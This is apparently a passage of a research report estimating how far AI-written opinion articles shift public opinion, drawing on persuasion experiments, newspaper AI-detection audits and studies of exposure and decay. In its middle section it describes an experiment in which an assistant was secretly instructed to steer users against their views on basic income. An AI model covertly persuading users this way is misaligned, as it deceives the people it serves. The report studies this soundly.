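All these results are about opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that AI conversations also raised the share of people signing a real petition, by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and instructing the chatbot to supply information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. So a value of b for opinions is of little use in predicting how many readers will act.

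### The contest with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) claim in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI is now more persuasive than experts. They had people in Britain discuss one of ten policy questions by text with either a leading AI model or a human, without telling them which. The human experts were debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

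Effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale, measured against people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

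The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap only slightly, and no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

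Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's normal lead to the number of checkable claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when they slowed it down. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect very well. The comparison between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters fits this explanation less well. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but persuaded no better. Fitting more claims into the same number of words may therefore help less than the overall pattern suggests.

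In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations (the median was ten). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. An effect that lasts ten months is hard to explain as politeness to the researchers, but about six-sevenths of the AI's original effect had disappeared.

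### Why conversation results do not apply to articles

Setting b for machine-written editorials to the largest well-measured number, such as the 13.9 points that AI averaged in the first two of these experiments, would more than double the whole estimate, because the middle value of b is 6.

A chatbot conversation exposes people to much more persuasive material than an op-ed does. Six replies of about 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas the op-eds took two to four minutes to read. The person also has to write back, which makes skimming difficult. The chatbot can respond to doubts the person has just expressed, while an editorial can address only those its writer anticipated. Even when the same model was used for both, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

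The AI led because it wrote more than its opponents during a live exchange, an advantage it would not have in an article. A columnist can spend a week collecting facts, and the reader then takes in human and machine prose at the same pace. The slowed-down AI, which had no lead over the best humans, is therefore the closer guide to print.

Comparisons with political advertising have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. The result is useful to a campaign choosing between chatbots and adverts, but the formats differ too much for it to reveal much about the effect of authorship.

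Few people will choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a machine. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) states the result of one long field experiment in its title.

### Written text, machine against human

The closest test of text written by newer models is part of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked British volunteers to give their reasons for a political opinion as bullet points and then to write a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph from the same bullet points. The volunteers could edit the AI's version, but most left it unchanged.

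The researchers then had 7,996 other people rate their agreement with a proposition before and after reading one of these paragraphs, without telling them how it had been written. The AI paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the human ones.

That average combines two groups of paragraph pairs. The researchers picked 200 pairs in which the AI version greatly changed how the writer came across, and 200 in which it made little difference. The AI had a 2.87-point advantage in the first group and no significant advantage in the second. The researchers had also dropped pairs whose writers preferred their own paragraph, which probably tilts the comparison towards the AI.

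The human writers were ordinary members of the public, and AI helped the weak ones most. It made writers seem clearer, better informed and more confident, but those whose own paragraphs already sounded confident gained only 2.6 points in perceived confidence, compared with 18.3 for those who sounded unsure. Newspaper columnists and government propagandists presumably have more in common with the confident writers. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that AI has an advantage near zero over these professionals, though an advantage of 1 to 3 points over an amateur's letter or blog post is plausible.

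*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found much the same when it pooled 12 comparisons from seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants. Language models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, that is a difference of half a point, with an interval from about 1 point worse than humans to about 2 points better.

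Results varied across the 12 comparisons by more than chance would explain. Seven used a single written message, and all seven relied on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One of these was the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, so the pooled result does not independently confirm that experiment's finding. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, subject and format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 SD lower in single messages than in conversations. That would be a large disadvantage for articles, but the researchers estimated five differences from only 12 results and warn against relying on the analysis.

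A larger and older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with many kinds of AI communicators, including newsreaders. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, the meta-analysis also found no difference between AI and humans in their effect on attitudes.

### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Most participants in these experiments did not know that a machine had written what they read. Some automated commentary is labelled, as in Il Foglio's AI edition, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require labels on some AI-made content. If labels made readers harder to persuade, b would have to be lower for labelled commentary.

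*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a controlled experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. But how persuasive people think an argument is can differ from how much it changes their opinions.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured the change in opinion directly. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about who wrote it. Nearly everyone given a label believed it.

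Opinions moved by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. They moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, but that difference was not significant either. The comparison with no label is the relevant one for a disclosure rule, because human-written articles would carry no label under most proposals. An AI label could still reduce the shift in opinion by about a point without the experiment detecting it. Older participants may be an exception, since they moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

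The 9.74 points are less useful as a value for b because they compare each person's answers before and after reading, without a control group that read no message. Gallegos and colleagues also chose rarely discussed policies that do not divide the parties, because they needed messages that would persuade. They also corrected factual errors in the text by hand.

The result is also limited by the label's wording, because "Expert AI model" is flattering and a plain notice that AI wrote the article might reduce persuasion more. The participants were also reacting to AI as they saw it in 2024. Since then, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, have found that people in the United States and Britain consider political outreach by chatbots less acceptable than outreach by humans, and trust the organisations behind it less. They asked people to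 judge a described encounter and did not measure persuasion. If readers dislike AI editorials enough to stop opening them, that loss should be counted in r. Warnings that teach people to distrust AI text in general are counter-messages and should be counted in c.

### The adjustment to b

For a competent model writing in place of a professional, b should stay at 3 to 10 points, with a middle value of 6. The best comparisons with skilled human persuaders show differences close to zero, and their margins of error, about 2 points either way, are smaller than b's range. Labeling the article as machine-written is no reason to change b either, although an estimate for a mainly older readership could be a point or two lower.

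Two situations justify a small correction. If an operator publishes everything a weak model produces without checking it, GPT-3's record suggests multiplying b by about 0.8, which lowers it from 6 to about 5. If the alternative to the machine is an amateur writer, it is reasonable to add 1 or 2 points to the machine's advantage, because the amateur's b is lower, while the machine-written article's own b stays at about 6.

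Future models could change this. The experiments on written text used models from 2025 or earlier, and better ones are already available. In the conversation experiments, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points to an average effect of 9.4, or 17%. If written text gained in the same proportion, b would rise from 6 to roughly 7. The gain may well be smaller, since size made no reliable difference among the companies' own models, or larger, if developers find better ways to train for persuasion. Repeating the estimate with b at 7 or 8 covers much of that uncertainty.

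An invented author's lack of reputation could affect persuasion more than the use of software to write the article. The range for b comes from op-eds that carried the names of real people and well-known newspapers. A new site with fictional reporters has neither, which is a reason to choose a value from the lower half of the range, whether humans or software write its articles.

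## How many people would read it

A language model can write an opinion article in seconds for almost nothing, but a person needs two to four minutes to read it. Three large American newspapers published 310 guest opinion pieces in one month of summer 2026, and reading them all at three minutes each would take more than 15 hours. A thousand automated sites, each publishing 20 articles a day, would add 1,000 hours of reading every day. People have no more time to read than before, so nearly all of those articles would go unread.

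Reach also depends on people and companies that the writer doesn't control. Opinion editors can publish only a limited number of pieces, search engines and social networks rank what they show, and many readers stay with the sources they know. Hackenburg and colleagues see a similar limit on the chatbots that out-argued expert debaters, because login and verification systems control access to the platforms where people could meet a persuasive AI. Companies will probably tighten those systems as AI improves.

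### Why exposure matters more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that if reach varies much more from message to message than the effect on each reader does, reach will mostly determine which messages matter.

The op-ed experiments described earlier fit this view. The most persuasive of the five op-eds moved the general sample 1.4 times as far as the average op-ed did, and the elite sample 1.9 times as far. The scale also limits persuasiveness. If an average article moves its readers 6 points, no article can be 17 times as persuasive, because the scale ends at 100. Audiences can vary far more, from a few dozen people to several hundred thousand.

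Suppose a brilliant article moves its 2,000 readers by 10 points, while a mediocre one moves its 400,000 readers by 3 points. In a country of 50 million adults, the brilliant article shifts average opinion by 0.0004 points and the mediocre one shifts it by 0.024 points, 60 times as much.

Researchers in public health reached the same conclusion long before language models. Hornik (2002) observed that much of the work on health campaigns goes into developing messages, although exposure predicts success and failure better than message quality does. Several large American projects against heart disease had inconsistent results, and Hornik suggests this may be because people did not see their messages often enough.

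People also tend to overestimate average exposure to problematic content. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of three common misperceptions that conflict with the research.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it compares strong messages with average ones and assumes that the average message works at all. Some messages backfire, such as the Chinese state media clips that made Americans less favourable to China, and showing those clips to more people would have hurt China's image further. Second, the two factors influence each other. Readers forward articles that strike them as new or well argued, so better writing can raise r even if it barely changes b. Survey experiments don't measure this effect because they give every participant the text.

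Another objection is that small effects can add up. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that the exposure in a typical media study is only a few percent of a person's lifetime exposure to media. One campaign advertisement can have a tiny effect even if persuasion has shaped nearly all of a person's political attitudes, because that person has seen thousands of other messages. Small measured effects therefore don't show that the media hardly matter. But the objection doesn't imply that any single campaign has a large effect, since each supplies only a small part of the total. It would become serious for automated commentary if machines wrote a large share of what people read about world affairs, and if their arguments differed from those human writers would have made.

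There may also be harms that r cannot measure. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to significantly shape election results in the near future, and worries more about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. People could lose trust because they have heard that machines write the opinion pages, even if they never read a machine-written article.

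### How much commentary is already machine-written

Automated text is most common in newspapers with small audiences. Besides their 44,803 opinion pieces, Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers through the detector Pangram in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of these articles as wholly or partly AI-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. About 40% of the articles that the researchers could match to circulation figures came from papers that sell between 1,000 and 7,000 copies a day. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and leave out online readers. Even so, counting articles gives the smallest papers far more weight than their readership justifies.

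Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, and 8% of those in English. Machine translation of human writing might explain some of the difference, although a small check by the researchers suggested that translated articles still register as human. Pangram flagged 4.3% of news articles about conflict and war, which is below average.

AI use is low at large papers, except on their opinion pages. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, but only 0.71% of other articles in the same papers. The share of opinion pieces flagged was 5.5% at the Post, 5.0% at the Journal and 2.9% at the Times. Flagged pieces on conflict, war and peace became about 12 times as common. Among them was a Journal article supporting Israel's arming of Gaza clans against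 Hamas, which Pangram labelled entirely AI-generated.

The news site Semafor published a newer count of guest pieces in August 2026 (Albergotti, 2026, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*). Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 guest pieces from the previous month (3%) as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 (13%) as partly AI-written. The other 260 (84%) appeared to be entirely human-written. The Times forbids guests to use AI for drafting and the Post makes them confirm that they did not use it, but Pangram flagged at least 12 guest pieces in the Times and 17 in the Post.

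Part of the difference between the 2025 audit's figure of under 5% and Semafor's 16% a year later comes from who was counted. The audit included staff columnists, who hardly used AI, while Semafor counted only guests, who wrote most of the pieces the audit flagged. The two figures therefore can't show how much AI use changed over the year.

### What the detector can and cannot establish

False positives probably inflate the totals only slightly. Pangram's makers, two of whom helped to write the newspaper audit, put its false-positive rate on news at 0.001%, while a spokesperson told Semafor it was 0.01%. Even at the higher rate, Pangram would wrongly flag only four or five of the audit's 44,803 opinion pieces, and it flagged about 430. The audit's 2022 figures provide a check that doesn't rely on the company's stated rates. Pangram flagged 0.1% of that year's opinion pieces, most of which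 appeared before ChatGPT was released. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the same error rate would account for only 0.1 percentage points of the 3.4% flagged in 2025.

Individual cases are less certain. Pangram scored a guest column in the Post by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, at 100%. Schnell told Albergotti that the essay came from his own thinking and that he used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against people whose first language isn't English. Even if the score is accurate about the wording, it may not show who came up with the argument.

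Pangram also cannot determine what a model contributed to a "mixed" article. The writer may have drafted everything and asked the model to polish it, or may have supplied an outline. In a test of 1,000 news articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78.4% of its "AI" verdicts. Russell and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the two tools treat mixed text. Neither count includes articles whose writers reworked the machine's draft thoroughly enough to escape detection.

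These doubts matter less for estimating influence than they would for a newspaper investigating one of its contributors. Whether the true share of guest pieces written mostly by AI is 2% or 6%, the papers have the same readers as before, and those readers read about as many op-eds.

### Who reads commentary on world affairs

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes news audiences as increasingly uneasy about shifting alliances, a strained world trading system and technological upheaval. This unease is a poor predictor of readership, because it can lead some people to read foreign news and others to stop following the news.

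Far fewer Americans read any given op-ed than read a newspaper. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center estimate that 65 million Americans, roughly a quarter of the country's adults, read printed newspapers "often" or "sometimes". These readers tend to be older, with a median age of about 58 in a 2017 study. Many read the local news or sport and skip the opinion pages, and those who read the opinion pages don't read every piece. The op-ed researchers estimated that even the most successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults, which is fewer than one person for every hundred who read a printed paper at least sometimes.

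An op-ed on a foreign subject will usually attract fewer readers than the most successful one, so 0.2% is close to an upper limit for a single piece in a national newspaper. Online sharing can push an article past that, but nobody should assume it will.

Reading is also concentrated in a small group of people. If a series of articles on a border dispute gets 100,000 reads, they could come from 100,000 people who each read one article or from 5,000 who each read 20. In a country of 50 million adults, r is 0.2% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. Commentary on foreign affairs is likely to be closer to the second case, because few people follow the subject closely and those who do read a lot.

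### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The best measurement of how often a persuasive message reaches people in everyday use comes from a chatbot study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own AI assistant and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Like commercial assistants, it could search the web, write code and create images. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, to become familiar with it, and came to trust it slightly more during that time.

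In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. A control group used the normal assistant. A "stealth" group used one with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The third group used the normal assistant, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

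The researchers did a lot to make persuasion easier. They chose basic income because few Americans have a settled opinion on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. They calculate that reaching the same share of people without those changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

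The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention.

| | Effect in SD | Effect in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | about 1 |
| The same, for people whom the persuasion actually reached | 0.068 | about 2 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | about 12 |

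The last column converts the researchers' results from a five-point scale. They also asked about a specific proposal for $1,500 a month. Stealth persuasion raised the share of people on the favoured side by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation raised it by 21 points.

The middle row is 0.034 divided by 0.51, because being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that argued the assigned side. Lack of exposure therefore explains only part of the tenfold gap between stealth and open persuasion. If everyone had received the message, the effect would have doubled but still been less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

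The rest of the gap comes from what people received. A typical stealth conversation included 54 words about basic income, as an aside from another topic, compared with 212 in the open one. Extra asides seem to have added nothing. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. Timing may also have mattered. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, although people were not randomly assigned to have a recent opening.

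The models themselves were persuasive enough. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had similar instructions to favour it, opinions moved by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later.

People in the stealth group were also slightly more likely than those in the control group to consider the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it just as much during the experiment. A company that slanted its assistant more strongly would have a larger effect on the users who stayed, but more users might leave.

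Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be too high or too low. Paying people to chat created more opportunities to influence them than ordinary life would, and opinions on a more divisive issue would probably have been harder to shift. But they kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study.

### From a chatbot to an article

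The finding most relevant to articles is that people seldom bring up politics when they choose their own subjects. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7% of conversations on the experiment's platform, less than half the share for economic problems. Velez and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Anthropic's analysis of American users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, though midterm elections were just over a month away, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind.

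The 0.7% figure suggests that forced-exposure experiments skip the hardest step, which is getting someone who was planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet to think about foreign policy at all. It doesn't estimate the readership for articles about Iran, because people may read about a war without discussing it with a chatbot.

The 60% is no guide to r for articles, because the participants had agreed to use the assistant and were paid for it, whereas a website has to attract readers. An assistant can also make a political remark in a conversation about household budgets, while people who aren't interested in an op-ed can skip it when they see the headline.

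The tiny effect on people who did get the message is an equally poor guide to b. Someone who opens an op-ed on sanctions has chosen to read about them and gets several hundred words, not 54, so the survey experiments with op-eds are the better comparison for that reader. Stealth persuasion had a tenth of the effect of open persuasion, but that result already includes people the message never reached. Reducing b to a tenth on that basis and then multiplying by a small r would count low reach twice.

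### Commentary that would have existed anyway

In a hypothetical country with 10 million adults, a newspaper's columns on a foreign war have 500,000 readers, or 5% of adults. The paper has always supported sending weapons. It now has a model write all ten of its weekly columns on the war, with the same arguments as before. An analyst who used a b of 6 and ignored decay and opposing arguments might credit automation with a shift of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points.

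If the staff would have written nine of those ten columns anyway, s is 0.9 and the shift due to automation is 0.03 points; if they would have written all ten, the shift is zero. The paper may still influence its readers, as it did before it had the model.

The same reasoning applies to most of the flagged op-eds in the three American papers, where authors often use the model as a ghostwriter. Even if an author would have written nothing without it, the editor would have filled the space with someone else's article.

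The effect depends on what the other article would have argued. If it would have taken the same side, nothing changes. An article on gardening would not have affected opinion about the war, so the automated piece has its full effect. If the editor would have run an argument against sending weapons, the automated piece also removes that argument's influence, and the difference is up to twice b (s = −1 in the formula). This is probably rare, but an operator could achieve it by crowding opponents out of a small market.

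Readers also substitute one article for another. A person with ten minutes for foreign news who opens an automated editorial usually leaves something else unread. If that would have been a human columnist's piece with the same opinion, the editorial adds nothing for that reader, even though the total number of articles has grown. Hackenburg and colleagues identify the same gap in research on AI conversations. They say nobody can work out the net effect of these conversations on society without knowing how often they displace other persuasion.

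A rough estimate of s can be made from the Russian-linked site DC Weekly, which published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using GPT-3. If its operators would otherwise have continued at the old rate, 42% of the later articles (1 ÷ 2.4) only replaced ones they would have published anyway. If each new article had as many readers as each old one, and the message did not change, s would be about 0.4. If the site's regular visitors instead spread the same amount of reading over more articles, s would be close to 1.

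### Setting r and s

The best estimate of r is the number of different people who spent long enough on at least one article to have read it, divided by the size of the public whose opinion is being studied. Usually only publishers have that reader count, so most estimates start from a larger figure and have to reduce it.

Estimates of readership usually start with page views. Suppose a site with commentary on a foreign war reports a million page views in a month, and a third come from automated programs. That leaves about 667,000. If each human visitor views four pages, that is about 167,000 people. If half of them leave after a headline or two, and 40% of the rest live in other countries, about 50,000 readers remain. In a country of 50 million adults, r is 0.1%. Dividing page views by the number of adults would have given 2%, which is 20 times too high.

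Follower counts need even larger reductions. A social network shows each post to only some of an account's followers, most of those who see it scroll past, and some followers may be fake. Followers who see only the headline have not had the exposure that b measures.

The number of articles published is the worst measure of readership, although it is often the easiest figure to find and the most alarming. An operator who publishes 10,000 articles may have fewer readers than a guest columnist who publishes one.

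Adding up the audiences of separate articles causes a less obvious error. Ten op-eds that each reach 0.2% of the public reach 2% together only if no one reads two of them. If the same people read all ten, r is still 0.2%, and the additional readings belong in m, the factor for repetition and decay. The combined reach will be nearer 0.2% if the articles all run in one newspaper, and could be close to 2% if they run in ten newspapers from different regions.

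These starting values are judgements, to be replaced wherever real data exist:

| Case | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| One op-ed in a major American newspaper, with a model in place of a ghostwriter | up to 0.2% | 0.9 to 1 |
| An established outlet that automates its existing columns | the measured readership of those columns | 0.9 to 1 |
| A propaganda site that uses a model to publish more | its measured readership | 0.4 to 1 |
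| A new site that argues a position few others publish | 0.002% | 0 to 0.3 |

The 0.002% in the last row is about 5,000 American adults, a hundredth of the figure for a very successful op-ed. Even that may be too high for an unknown site. The value of s is low in that row because, without the site, people would have little commentary of that kind to read.

Anyone who uses a persuasion rate from a published study also needs to check what reach the study assumed. *Blameocracy* (2025), an analysis of political rhetoric and campaign donations, had data on how far donations differed between places but not on what share of people the rhetoric had reached. If it reached one person in ten, the persuasion rate was about 9.45%. If it reached everyone, the same data imply a rate of only about 0.95%, because reach is in the denominator. Both pairs of rate and reach give the same total effect, but combining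 the 9.45% rate with a reach of 50% would make that effect five times too large.

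## How long the effect lasts and what repetition adds

The factor m accounts for repetition and decay. It is 1 when a person has just finished a first article, falls as the effect fades, and rises if further articles add to the effect.

### What is left after a week

In the op-ed experiments, about half the effect remained after 10 to 30 days. Baum and colleagues ran three experiments with American adults to test whether the effects of partisan news persist in the same way.

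The first study involved about 7,400 people in November 2017. Some read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, some an MSNBC article in favour, and others an article about grocery shopping. The researchers questioned them again after one week, when about 4,900 replied, and after two weeks, when about 4,500 did. The analysis of persistence used people who chose their own article in the second week, to make the test more like ordinary life. The Fox article moved readers against legalisation by 0.14 SD at first, by about the same after a week and by 0.22 SD after two weeks. The apparent growth may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.07 to 0.37. The MSNBC article had no detectable effect at any point.

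The other two experiments, in July 2021, were about breaking up large technology companies. In one, 3,816 people read two articles, and in the other, 3,367 people watched a video. Participants then chose which of nine listed companies they would break up. A week later, only 1,487 of the article readers and 1,830 of the video viewers answered again.

| What people read or watched | Change in companies picked, same day | A week later | Share left |
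|---|---|---|---|
| Fox articles | −0.21 | near 0 | almost none |
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 | more than all |
| Fox video | −0.31 | −0.11 | 37% |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 | 47% |

Added together regardless of direction, the four effects were about half as large after a week as on the first day. That agrees with the op-ed result, but the individual figures differ too much to rely on any one of them. After a week, none of the effects on a broader index of attitudes to the companies was statistically significant.

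*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* suggests that some of this fading may occur because people stop answering out of politeness to the researchers, rather than because they forget. If a 6-point effect fell to 3 points only because politeness wore off, the true effect was 3 points from the start and hasn't faded, so the effects of several articles could add up for longer.

### Why advertising fades faster

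Campaign advertising loses its effect much sooner. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw ran a randomised experiment with television adverts during Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. According to a passage quoted in Washington Monthly, enough advertising for the average household to see ten adverts raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points in the same week. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, practically zero.

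*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the adverts that had run in each person's area. Half the adverts' effect was gone in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, it took only one or two days. In the presidential race, though, 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks.

Hill and colleagues also estimate that if one presidential candidate runs two adverts a day for six weeks and the other runs one, the first gains 2.9 percentage points of the vote, with roughly half of that coming from the last week. A single day's advantage is worth about half a point, so the gain would be 21 points if the daily effects simply added up over the 42 days. In the lower-level races, adverts appeared to win votes briefly, but the researchers found no sign of any long-term effect.

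One explanation for the pattern is that people form opinions in two ways. Most people answer a survey from whatever they can remember, so an advert affects their answer only while they remember it. A minority think about each message as it arrives and adjust a running judgement, which can outlast any memory of the message. People who choose to read an op-ed probably have more in common with this minority, so for articles, the op-ed results are a better guide to m than the advertising results are.

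Close attention doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Newswise describes an experiment in which the political scientist Mitchell gave participants new information about an invented candidate each week for 12 weeks. The information affected their judgement, but its effect had faded a week later.

### Whether a second article adds anything

The first experiment by Baum and colleagues also tested repetition by requiring some participants to read a partisan article in both of the first two weeks. Two articles were not reliably more persuasive than one. But with nine possible combinations of articles, no group had more than 148 people, and the result was extremely imprecise. For Fox, the effect of two articles could have been anything from about −5 to 6 times the effect of one.

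The researchers then calculated how many participants a better experiment would need. Even if a second Fox article added as much as the first, the simplest design would need more than 11,000 and the full design more than 33,000. If the second article added less, which they consider more likely, both designs would need even more. They conclude that few researchers could afford to measure accumulation this way. So the lack of experimental evidence for accumulation is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

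Earlier experiments gave mixed results on repetition. Baum and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Levendusky, in which people read editorials from their own political side. Several editorials had more effect than one, but the second added less than the first. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, tested news articles on 1,324 people and found that repeating the same emphasis did not systematically strengthen the effect, though it could when little time passed between the two readings.

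Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015) provide the clearest evidence that repetition adds to the effect, in *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*. They gave Dutch participants either one article about spending on care for the elderly or four different articles over two weeks, all stressing the same advantages or the same disadvantages. Four articles had a stronger and longer-lasting effect than one, most clearly among people with moderate political knowledge.

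That experiment had only 296 participants, and its timing favoured repetition. At the two-week comparison, one group had just read its fourth article, while the other had read its only article two weeks earlier. By the final survey, four weeks had passed since the first group's last article and six weeks since the second group's. Some of the advantage of repetition may therefore come from having read an article more recently.

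Repetition can also put people off. In a 2023 study summarised in Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*, 845 people were repeatedly shown messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages harder to follow and more tiring as they went on, and became less likely to support measures against climate change. Those who trusted it found the messages easier and became more supportive. An average over both groups could show almost no effect even though repetition had changed opinion in each.

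### Merseyside without the Sun

The best evidence that the effect builds up slowly comes from a newspaper boycott that has lasted more than 30 years. In April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The Sun, Britain's most widely read tabloid, falsely blamed the supporters and accused them of stealing from the dead. People across Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying it.

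The Sun was also the country's most important Eurosceptic newspaper (opposed to European integration). Because the boycott had nothing to do with Europe, people lost this coverage without having chosen to avoid it. Foos and Bischof (2022), in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, used the boycott to estimate how the coverage had affected public opinion. They took answers from a long-running national survey on whether Britain should stay in the European Community, later the European Union, and compared the change on Merseyside after 1989 with the change in the rest of Northern England.

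The share of people on Merseyside who said they read the Sun fell from 18% to 7%, while it stayed the same elsewhere in the North. Support for leaving the EU fell by 11 percentage points more on Merseyside than in the rest of the North, with estimates from 7 to 17 points depending on the model. Most of this drop in support came between 1989 and 1994. It was largest among unskilled and semi-skilled workers, who had been the most likely to read the Sun. In the 2016 referendum, the Leave vote on Merseyside was 8 to 9 points lower than predicted from its 1975 result and the trend in the rest of the North.

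UnHerd (2019) criticised an early version of the study and suggested other explanations. Euroscepticism on Merseyside was already falling before 1989, and the area votes Labour, which was becoming more pro-European. Manchester, a similar city without a boycott, voted 60.4% for Remain in 2016, compared with 58.2% in Liverpool.

Foos and Bischof have reasonable answers to these points. Opinion on Merseyside and in the rest of the North moved in parallel before the disaster, so a shared trend can't explain why they diverged afterwards. Labour had already committed to staying in the Community by the 1987 election, and the result held when the researchers compared supporters of the same party. The study measures the change in opinion, whereas the Manchester figure gives only its level in 2016, and Merseyside started out more Eurosceptic than the rest of the North. Foos and Bischof also considered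 whether European regional funding explained the drop in Euroscepticism, but Merseyside received special priority only from 1994, after most of the drop.

UnHerd's objection to the size of the effect is harder to answer. By one estimate, the Sun's daily sales on Merseyside fell from 55,000 to 12,000, a loss of 43,000 buyers, or only about 3% of the population. But several people read each copy. Nationally, the paper had about 10 million readers for 3.6 million copies, and at that rate the lost readers would be about 8% of the population, fairly close to the 11 points in the survey. Even so, if readership and Euroscepticism both fell by 11 points, every lost reader would have had to change sides, and the persuasion rate, calculated in the usual way, would be above 100%.

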